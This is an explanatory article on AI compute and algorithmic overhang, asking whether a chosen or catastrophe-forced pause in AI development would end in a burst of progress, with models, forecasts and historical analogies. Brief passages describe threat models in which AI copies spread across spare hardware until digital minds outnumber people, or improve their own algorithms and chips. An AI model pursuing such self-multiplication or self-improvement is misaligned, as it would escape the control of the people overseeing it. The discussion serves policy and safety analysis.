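# Algorithmic and hardware overhang after an involuntary pause in AI development

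## What an overhang is and how a catastrophe differs from a chosen pause

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is the gap between the capability developers have reached and the capability they could quickly reach with the inputs they already have. Such a gap can open when something holds developers back while chips and methods keep improving. Critics of proposals to pause AI development warn that if training stops for five years, much of the missing progress may arrive quickly once training resumes.

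Their argument concerns a chosen pause, in which developers or governments halt or limit AI development while the rest of the economy carries on. But AI development could also stop because a war, a pandemic or the loss of chip production left developers unable to continue. An involuntary stall might damage the inputs that the argument assumes will keep growing, so it is not obvious that an overhang would still form.

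### Compute, training and effective compute

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers by training, in which chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Running a trained model is called inference. Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day.

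Training, inference and the experiments researchers run to find better methods all use compute, the computing work that chips can do. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats compute as a frontier developer's main input, with customers, capability research and safety research competing for the same chips. Gan also cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

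Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers can get from a unit of physical compute, relative to some starting date. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. Two years later, better methods can produce an equally good model with 25 units, so algorithmic efficiency has risen from 1 to 4. If the developer has meanwhile doubled its stock of chips, it can use 200 units, and its effective compute is 200 × 4 = 800, eight times what it was. If a disaster has instead destroyed half the original chips, its effective compute is 50 × 4 = 200, still twice what it was.

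Forecasters also use effective compute to measure the gap between two levels of capability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that training artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a system able to do all cognitive tasks, takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training a system that could readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2022. This measure treats gains from chips and gains from methods alike, but the distinction matters greatly in a catastrophe, because a bomb that destroys a data centre leaves a published method unharmed.

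### Two meanings of hardware overhang

The term "overhang" is older than the debate about pauses, and it first described a different situation. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, an article that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-wrote, supposes that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. When someone finally writes the software, a large amount of cheap hardware already exists to run it. Copies could spread across the existing machines until digital minds outnumbered people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by a research group that studies the future of AI, likewise defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does. If the software came first, the earliest powerful systems would be expensive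 and therefore rare.

In this older sense, an overhang matters after the first human-level system exists. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how long the step from there to a radically superior machine would take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of turning effort into improvement. One reason to expect low recalcitrance is that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. One participant in the reading group was unconvinced, and asked why the project would not have bought the extra hardware already if it was cheap and useful.

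Any claim about an overhang has to explain why developers left an available input unused. In the older account, they lacked the software to use it. In debates about pauses since 2023, the explanation is a rule against large training runs, and the meaning of "overhang" has changed accordingly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 post, defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. One could measure it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

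People have never consistently distinguished the two meanings. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* preferred that AGI arrive soon, partly because this would mean "less of a compute overhang", and forum readers disagreed about which meaning OpenAI intended. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about having enough hardware is meaningful only relative to the methods of the time. The post proposes defining the term as how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs, which is close to AI Impacts' definition.

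An algorithmic overhang builds up when researchers have found better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes overhangs in hardware efficiency, software efficiency, and investment, where an investment overhang is money that developers could spend on AI but have not yet spent.

Both senses of hardware overhang matter for an involuntary stall, because a catastrophe can produce one without the other. A reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that about 10,000 graphics chips had trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that about 8 could run it. If that guess is roughly right, the hardware used for one training run could run more than a thousand copies of the resulting model. Suppose a war ended chip production but spared the installed chips and the stored weights. People could still run many copies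 of existing models, which is the older kind of overhang, but they would have no spare hardware for a larger training run.

### The argument against pauses in five premises

The claim that a pause ends in a jump bundles together several claims, and they can fail separately:

1. Frontier training stops.
2. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime.
3. Algorithms keep improving in the meantime.
4. The restriction ends suddenly.
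5. Developers can catch up with where they would have been, and they choose to do so.

The last two come from a 2023 post in which AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the policy is suddenly reversed or evaded and progress can largely catch up. The second and third explain why there would be anything to catch up with.

Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* quantifies the second premise. A developer's total compute after *t* months is K(t) = K₀e^(Gt), where K₀ is its starting compute and G is a growth rate set so that compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. A year of waiting therefore quadruples it. A developer that used to give half its compute to capability research can then repeat its earlier progress at the same pace with one eighth. If it goes back to using half, it moves twice as fast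 as before at any given level of capability, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), applies this to two countries that have agreed to pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with 5.74 months if it waited two years. Growing compute accounts for the whole difference. Gan describes the inputs in both papers as scenario assumptions, not estimates, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size. The direction depends on G being positive, and Gan lists as a limitation that compute growth is set outside the model. That assumption is at least reasonable during a chosen pause.

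### Three kinds of involuntary stall

Catastrophes differ in what survives them, and three reference cases cover most of the range. In a halt without destruction, a pandemic or an economic collapse stops frontier training but leaves chips and chip factories (fabs) intact. In a factory loss, something destroys or cuts off advanced chip production, but most installed chips survive. The standard example is a blockade of Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC has its main fabs. In general destruction, a large war destroys data centres, power supply and fabs.

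Real events will not always fit one of these three cases. *War in Iran and AI*, written by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, describes a conflict that had disrupted about 10 per cent of the world's oil supply, along with exports of natural gas and helium, and in which Iran had struck a few data centres in the Gulf states. The conflict had elements of all three cases, but on a far smaller scale.

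The large literature on chosen pauses includes plans for a moratorium that would last until people had justified confidence that development could safely continue, as in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and formal work on when to build superintelligence, such as Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Little has been written about involuntary stalls, and much of it is in forum posts. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war over Taiwan would slow AI by disrupting access to compute, but reports that a search for forecasts of the effect turned up only discussions more than two years old. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* is unusual in naming both war and a hardware overhang as factors in the timing of AI.

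*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models military strikes on AI infrastructure, has the most developed quantitative treatment among these works. It compares destroying installed compute with attacking the chip supply chain and calculates how long each would delay a country from reaching set levels of effective compute. An overhang also concerns how fast capability rises once work resumes, and for that one mostly has to extrapolate from the writing about pauses to conditions its authors did not have in mind.

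### Which premises a catastrophe may break

Frontier training stops almost by definition in a halt without destruction and in general destruction. Whether it stops after a loss of chip factories is less clear, because nobody has forbidden it and developers can keep training on the chips already installed. If they adopt each better method as researchers find it, no stock of unused methods builds up. Progress would then be slow for as long as the shortage lasts, with little overhang when it ends. A catastrophe may also strike one country and spare another, in which case frontier development continues elsewhere.

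A catastrophe weakens the second premise most. If chip factories are lost, the stock of chips stops growing, so G in Gan's equation is zero. A developer that then stopped for a year would restart with the same compute and reach each point on its old path a year late, with no burst of progress. If the destruction is general, the stock shrinks. On the same square-root assumption, a developer that lost three quarters of its compute would do research half as fast as before.

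Intact factories are not enough to support the premise, because someone has to keep ordering chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a chosen pause lowers demand for nearly every input to progress, including chip research, new production capacity and new entrants to the field. Commenters replied that video games and the running of existing models would keep chip sales up. That reply has some force for a deliberate pause in a healthy economy, but much less for an economic collapse, which would also reduce demand from those buyers.

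The direction of the effect is uncertain for algorithms. Ideas survive physical damage better than machines do, but researchers need time, salaries and some hardware to test them. AI Impacts also notes that some algorithmic improvements only become available or useful at larger scales. A pandemic that kept researchers at home with remote access to idle chips might slow them very little, whereas a war that drafted them, or diverted every working data centre to other uses, might stop their work almost completely.

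A pause set by law or treaty can end suddenly. AI Impacts lists several routes: a restriction expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a rival's progress. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan describes, the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040, with inspectors counting chips in between. Because the dates are fixed, developers would know years ahead what to prepare for.

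Catastrophes have no scheduled end, and the formal end of one may change little in practice. The United States and Iran agreed on 8 April 2026 to a ceasefire that would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but Epoch AI reported that, a day later, shipping had not meaningfully resumed. A day is a short time, but a bombed fab would take far longer to recover than a shipping lane. Halts without destruction are again the exception, because a financial recovery or the end of an epidemic could quickly put idle data centres back to work.

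AI Impacts describes two simple models of how AI progress might resume after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The post places the truth somewhere between the two and gives reasons to doubt a full return. A very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth the size a year earlier, and AI progress itself brings in the revenue, investment and talent needed for further progress. A catastrophe would cut off that money and scatter those people more thoroughly than a regulation would.

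A country's willingness to catch up could rise or fall after a catastrophe. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* assumes that an attacked country keeps racing to develop AI despite the sabotage, and a government that has just fought a war may well want advanced AI more than before and care less about what it costs. But after widespread destruction, the same government would first need its engineers and electricity for more urgent repairs.

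## Why a chosen pause might end in a burst of progress

The best-known statement of the overhang argument concerns the timing of AGI rather than pauses. It appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 account of OpenAI's thinking by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He distinguished the date AGI arrives from the speed of "takeoff", the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. In a passage reproduced on a forum page as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely. If AGI arrives early, the world has fewer chips, so developers have less spare hardware for copying the first AGI or training its successors. Everyone then has longer to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

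A pause instead delays AGI, and if chip production continues, more hardware will be available when AGI arrives. Altman also reported that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If that holds generally, researchers who spend a pause studying an ageing model learn less than they would in the same time with a stronger one. A pause would then give them extra time early but leave them less time later, when it is more useful because models are more dangerous and more informative. AI Impacts, which doubts much of the argument, agrees that time becomes more valuable to safety researchers as very dangerous systems get closer.

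Some of the people who worry about this do not want AI development to go fast. Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He also warns that a moratorium could let compute accumulate and leave many developers just below the permitted level, ready to race when the moratorium ends. Even Altman suggested in his statement that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute. Such an agreement would itself create an overhang unless chip production slowed too.

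The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes a pause in which the US government temporarily requires AI companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. Frontier training would stop, but the companies would still earn revenue and so still have a reason to buy chips. The group concedes that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run, and that companies might generate training data in advance. After two years, a company could have more chips, more money, cheaper inference and a stock of data, and it could use them all at once.

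### Two models of a restart

AI Impacts' two simple models lead to very different estimates of how much progress those inputs would produce in the first few months. In one, development returns to the underlying curve, and in the other, it resumes at the old rate. If developers return to the curve after a pause from 2030 to 2035, they soon have the systems they would have had in 2035 without the pause, so they make five years of progress in a short time. If they resume at the old rate, they spend 2035 to 2040 doing what they would have done between 2030 and 2035, and the pause delays progress by five full years. A developer that pauses alone can recover its lead over its rivals in the first model, but has used up that lead in the second.

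To choose between them, AI Impacts suggests imagining that someone had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute accounts for most of the progress, and a developer can return to the earlier trend by buying enough chips. If it would have been much worse, it would have lacked what researchers learned in the years between, which chips alone cannot replace. A similar question is whether a developer today could do a training run of 10^28 operations, about 500 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, without wasting most of the compute.

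A similar question is how efficiently a developer can turn money into training compute and capability. At one extreme, it can do so with any sum, and at the other, spending on a run much larger than any before it brings almost no extra benefit. AI Impacts again expects the truth to lie between these extremes but does not guess where.

Whether a pause ends in a burst of progress depends partly on what it restricts. A ban on all AI research would leave developers with better chips but old methods. A cap on the largest training runs would let them keep learning from smaller ones, so they would end the pause closer to where they would have been without it. How much they could learn without large amounts of compute is a separate question, which matters more if a catastrophe causes the pause.

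### Gan's model of the catch-up

Gan describes capability research with one equation:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

F is capability, which in Gan's scenario runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share used for capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to this compute, xK. Gan sets ε at 1/2, the square-root assumption mentioned earlier. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI at level F. It rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better models help build their successors. Gan chooses the remaining constant so that F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 without a pause.

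Now suppose the developer starts the climb τ months late. Its compute has kept growing at rate G, so at every stage of the climb it has e^(Gτ) times as much as it would have had at the same stage of the original path. If it cuts its research share from x₀ to x₀e^(−Gτ), the two factors cancel:

x₀e^(−Gτ)K(τ + u) = x₀K(u)

Here u is the number of months since the climb began. Research gets the same compute at each stage as on the original path, so the developer reaches every milestone exactly τ months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. With Gan's six-month doubling time, e^(Gτ) is 4 after a year, which explains the fall from one half to one eighth in the previous section.

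Neither φ nor ε appears in the identity, so using it does not require knowing how research responds to compute. The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. The late developer would need a quarter of its compute if compute doubled every 12 months, about 35 per cent if it doubled every 24 months, and the original half if it did not grow.

The identity as it stands describes a restart with no burst, in which the developer moves at its old pace and has three eighths of its compute free for other uses, such as safety research. This is why Gan is interested in it. A burst happens only if the developer puts half of its compute back into capability research, as a developer with rivals probably would.

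The same equation gives the size of that burst. With all the capability terms on one side, it becomes dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt, so each milestone takes a fixed amount of accumulated research effort, whenever the developer does the work. With Gan's numbers, effort per month doubles every 12 months, since it grows with the square root of compute. In convenient units, the effort accumulated by month t is 2^(t/12) − 1, and the 18-month climb takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. A developer that pauses for the first year starts accumulating effort at month 12 and finishes at month T, when 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, which gives T = 23.2. The climb then takes 11.2 months instead of 18, and the 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. The delay is short because the developer skipped its least productive year, when it had the fewest chips.

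Applied to longer pauses at the start of the climb, the formula gives the following.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart, relative to the start of the pause | Months from restart to the end of the climb | Delay to the end of the climb, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 4 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

The paused developer falls between AI Impacts' two models. It gets closer to the old curve with each milestone but never fully returns to it, and slower hardware growth moves it towards the other model. If the climb would still take 18 months without a pause, and compute doubles every 12 months, a one-year pause delays the end of the climb by 7.6 months. The delay is 9.4 months if compute doubles every 24 months, and the full 12 months if compute doesn't grow.

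The last row of the table is not a realistic forecast, because eighteen months of research in one month would leave no time for a large training run to finish, or for anyone to learn from one run before designing the next. Gan's equation includes no minimum time for these steps, so it probably exaggerates the burst after a long pause. It may understate the burst after a short one, because in the model nobody discovers anything while capability research is stopped, so the only overhang comes from hardware.

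The calibration is also illustrative. Gan takes several of its numbers from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example". The six-month doubling time is based on data, but the data measure the compute that developers used for training. That compute grew partly because budgets grew, and a pause might change budgets.

### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

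In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He had in mind a worldwide five-year ban on AI progress that governments then lift completely. A true precedent would have a clear trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then unusually fast growth back towards the trend, made possible by some input that had kept improving during the pause.

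He searched two collections, which together contained several hundred graphs. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track the average cost and output of a technology over time. AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which track record performances. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again. He knew of no good example, and only one case came close.

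That case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to more urgent work in the Second World War, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record still fell slightly short of its old trend before stalling again. Heninger gave the case limited weight because so few people and so little money were involved. He suggested that somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if fast cars had mattered more.

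In this case, the war that caused the pause also funded the improvement in the crucial input. If a war caused an involuntary stall in AI by destroying chip factories, it would instead reduce the supply of a crucial input.

The other cases fit less well. The graph for optical cables looks most like an overhang, because progress flattened and then quickly returned to its earlier trend. But the technology itself caused the flat stretch, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once and earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators have also advanced in steps, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looked more promising, since general industrial methods improved during the ban and distillers abroad kept working. But Heninger could not find usable data on the cost of producing alcohol. People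 drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He used nuclear power to test what people expect. Its advocates argue that lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If costs had kept falling as they did in the 1960s, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, and no advocate predicts anything like that. One reader, however, saw a kind of overhang in the several generations of better reactors that engineers have designed but utilities have mostly not built. The workforce and factories that would have grown up around those reactors do not exist, so this reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt itself and faster later.

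Heninger found no clear overhang in several hundred graphs, but only a handful showed a technology that stopped for outside reasons while its main input kept improving. One of those technologies partly caught up. The survey is good evidence that overhangs are rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about what happens once the conditions for one are in place.

Readers also suggested the navies between the world wars as an example. The Washington Naval Conference had restricted battleship construction, and the treaty system collapsed in 1936. US naval tonnage then rose from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The reader who argued for this example calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the war, and pointed out that aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years.

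Heninger looked up tonnage figures for many countries from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He stopped trusting the figures after a writer on naval history persuaded him that they mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and ships in service with ships in reserve. At some points they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The same writer argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that it would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war. This objection is hard to answer because an overhang is a return towards the path a technology would otherwise have followed, and the war had changed that path.

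A more general reply to Heninger is that AI may differ from cables and cars. Researchers have often beaten the best existing results soon after a hardware upgrade by trying methods that the old hardware could not run. If compute limits AI, a pause in which compute accumulates would remove that limit. AI can also help to design its successors, unlike a faster aeroplane. The land speed record partly supports this reply, because a single input had limited it too. But jet engines improved because air forces and airlines wanted them, and racing cars were almost none of the market. AI developers, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of the chips they would be waiting for.

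### Whether chips and methods would keep improving

The main objection to the argument from overhang risk in the 2023 forum post is that a pause would likely reduce demand for nearly all the inputs to AI progress. The post adds that some inputs depend on others, so developers may have to work through much of an overhang one step at a time, which could take nearly as long after the pause as it would have taken before. The author would be much less surprised by a sharp jump if a pause held back only one input while the rest grew normally.

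The author's main evidence was a shortage of AI chips during the 2023 boom. If chip makers invested too cautiously to meet demand when sales were soaring, they would presumably be even more cautious after losing their largest customers. Commenters replied that a shortage can have other causes. Factories take time to build however eager the manufacturer is, and a dominant supplier such as Nvidia can profit from producing less than customers want. A later reader found better evidence for the author's side in attempts to build and restart nuclear power stations for data centres, which suggest that even the inputs that take longest to expand respond to demand from AI.

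One commenter estimated the jump after a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics chip, each four times as good as the last, for a gain of 64 times. Algorithms would improve at least as fast, for another factor of 64, and developers' budgets would double every year, for a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these give a jump of about 32,000 times.

This estimate is too high. Nvidia has taken about two years over each recent generation, so three years would bring an 8-fold gain rather than a 64-fold one. Applying the same correction to algorithms reduces the total to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. That would still be a very large jump, but it assumes that all three inputs grow as if there were no pause. Budgets are the least likely to do so, because it is hard to see why investors would double their spending every year on frontier training that nobody is allowed to do.

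How far demand would fall depends on what the pause forbids. Another commenter thought that a pause in only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place, because existing models were already valuable enough to sustain chip sales and most research. This fits the AI Futures Project's version, in which every chip is used to serve customers. The objection applies better to Heninger's total ban, which he expected to drive investors away quickly and talented people more slowly, though he thought the people would take longer to win back. Another reader doubted that anyone would avoid the field unless they expected the pause to last at least five years. That seems too confident about new graduates choosing a career, but fair about the chip industry, which makes commitments years ahead. A short pause could therefore end before it had affected chip supply.

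Whether progress surges after a pause also depends on how the pause ends. Heninger argued that governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it usually still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar conference of 1975. An AI pause that was replaced by safety rules in the same way would release its overhang slowly, if at all.

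### Whether progress without a pause would be smooth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute a different part of the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the claim that developers should advance quickly so that the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's hardware, which would prevent a breakthrough from suddenly releasing thousands of fast copies.

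They reply that rapid change could come anyway, because they think intelligence probably has thresholds. Apes evolved into humans gradually, but still far too quickly for other animals to adapt. An AI that took up much of the world's compute might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. They see a lot of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if training a model takes far more hardware than running it, the end of any big training run frees enough chips to run many copies.

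The last of these points is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. An overhang in the older sense already appears after every large training run, and a pause would only enlarge it. The argument from thresholds is more speculative. It also weakens the overhang argument less than the paper suggests, because someone who expects a dangerous jump with or without a pause may still prefer it to happen while less hardware is available.

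Yudkowsky and Soares also call it practically a non sequitur that growing stronger AIs as early as possible helps anyone learn to make them safe. They think safety research needs a long series of steps that nobody can rush. Altman disagreed, and thought the best safety work came from the most capable models. Both views could be partly right, because some safety problems may need years of thought while others need a strong model to experiment on. If so, a pause would help with the first kind and do little for the second.

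Their last point is that Altman cited overhang as a reason to move early, then went on to build far more computing hardware. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's motives. It also weakens the argument for early AGI somewhat, because that argument assumed the world would have few chips when AGI arrived, and a rush to build data centres makes that less true. But it does not show that a pause would avoid overhang. If anything, faster growth in hardware makes the burst in Gan's model larger.

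### A pause that helps less and a pause that does harm

The overhang argument suggests that a pause would delay progress by less than the pause's own length, which is a weaker claim than the one people often use it to support, that a pause would make things worse. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause delays the end of the climb by 5.2 months, so the most capable system still arrives later than it would have without the pause. The same is true of every pause in the table. One of Heninger's critics, who was convinced that a pause would produce an overhang, conceded that total progress by any later date would still be lower than without the pause.

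A pause does harm only if the time lost is worth more than the time gained. The one-year pause adds 12 months before the climb and removes 6.8 from it, so a month during the climb would have to be worth more than about 1.8 months before it. For the five-year pause, which adds 60 months and removes 17, the ratio is about 3.5. A forum commenter who guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute equally to progress reached a similar ratio, with six months gained now for three lost later.

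Ratios like these are plausible. If safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, a month near the end could easily be worth four at the beginning. But an average can mislead, because institutions may cope with a climb that takes 11 months and fail completely when it takes one. The risk of catastrophe also depends on more than the number of months. In Gan's scenario, an early pause slightly reduces that risk even when nobody learns anything from the delay.

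The forum post against the argument points out that safety researchers lose time to a burst only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have covered the same ground without a pause. Many people who expect most safety work to happen near the end also expect that final period to last no more than a couple of years. On that view, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers exhausted the overhang within months, which the author thinks unlikely. The post also notes that a pause gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. Since the direct effect of a pause is delay and the burst is a side effect, the author puts the burden of proof on those who think the side effect is larger. That seems right as a starting point, but it does not settle the case of a short pause just before a dangerous threshold, where the two effects could be close in size.

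Some supporters of a pause reply that a pause ending in a sudden jump has failed. This is nearly true by definition, but it does not help a government that cannot be sure its pause will last. More practical responses concern the design of the pause. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising a ceiling on training compute, or requiring safety audits of training runs, so that the restrictions do not all lift on one date. Governments could also slow the accumulation of chips, although *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists the need for such a plan among the open questions.

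AI Impacts concludes that it is "far too strong" to claim that slowing AI would be bad because it would create an overhang. Even a cap on training compute, the case that best supports this claim, need not cause a harmful burst. The claim clearly does not apply to some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, because developers would then have no growing stock of cheap chips to use when the slowdown ended. Losing the world's leading chip factories would raise the price of compute more than any tax or regulation that governments have seriously considered.

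## Whether algorithmic ideas accumulate when computers are scarce

If a catastrophe cuts off the supply of new chips, any overhang has to come mostly from better methods. The number of new methods researchers could find would depend partly on compute, because frontier developers use far more of it on experiments than on final training runs.

### From an idea to a frontier model

A typical improvement begins when a researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way for a model to keep track of word order. She tries it on a small model, which might take a few chips for a few days. If it helps, her team repeats the test on larger and larger models, which takes more compute each time but better predicts how the change will work at full size. The developer then combines the change with many others in a frontier run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and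 Wu, 2026) describes how companies also use compute before the final run to generate training data and to train models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Researchers could still come up with ideas without chips, and they could run small experiments on almost any surviving machines. Larger tests would be harder to replace. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason at length before answering would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, but it became very valuable with later models. A researcher with only small machines could have tested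 that idea and dropped it.

### How fast methods improve in normal years

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at three times a year for models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. This central estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

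Newer estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is 10-fold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

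These numbers partly measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Developers can do this with little compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation requires the larger model to exist, and it doesn't by itself produce a more capable one. After a catastrophe, catch-up progress would therefore help developers regain earlier capabilities more than it would help them exceed those capabilities. On the forum page for *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one commenter thought the estimate was too high even as a measure of catch-up.

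The ranges are wide because few models have publicly known training compute. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival of similar capability and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, this implies that efficiency rises by an implausible factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year. Efficiency probably rises severalfold a year, but the data are too sparse to put much weight on a particular number.

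Epoch AI also thinks that much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense. People could continue some of the work on data with few chips, such as filtering text or writing exercises for models. But AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and that spending would quickly stop in an economic collapse.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

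Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, have the most direct model of how a compute shortage affects AI progress. They measure capability by the time horizon tracked by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially at nearly the same rate over a similar period.

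Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to experiments, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. The second equation leaves out researchers on the assumption that compute is the main constraint. That assumption also rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

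Now suppose that experimental compute grows steadily. If A grows too fast, ideas become harder to find faster than the extra experiments can make up for, and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. A therefore settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = s(1 + λ/β)g

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025, s must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. In the long run, all algorithmic progress in this model comes from growing compute.

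The paper tests whether s is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. Horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top. The paper calls this evidence consistent with its theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families.

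They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, AI that can do month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years. If the levelling off is real, delays get longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. These dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025, so they are less useful than the proportional relationship.

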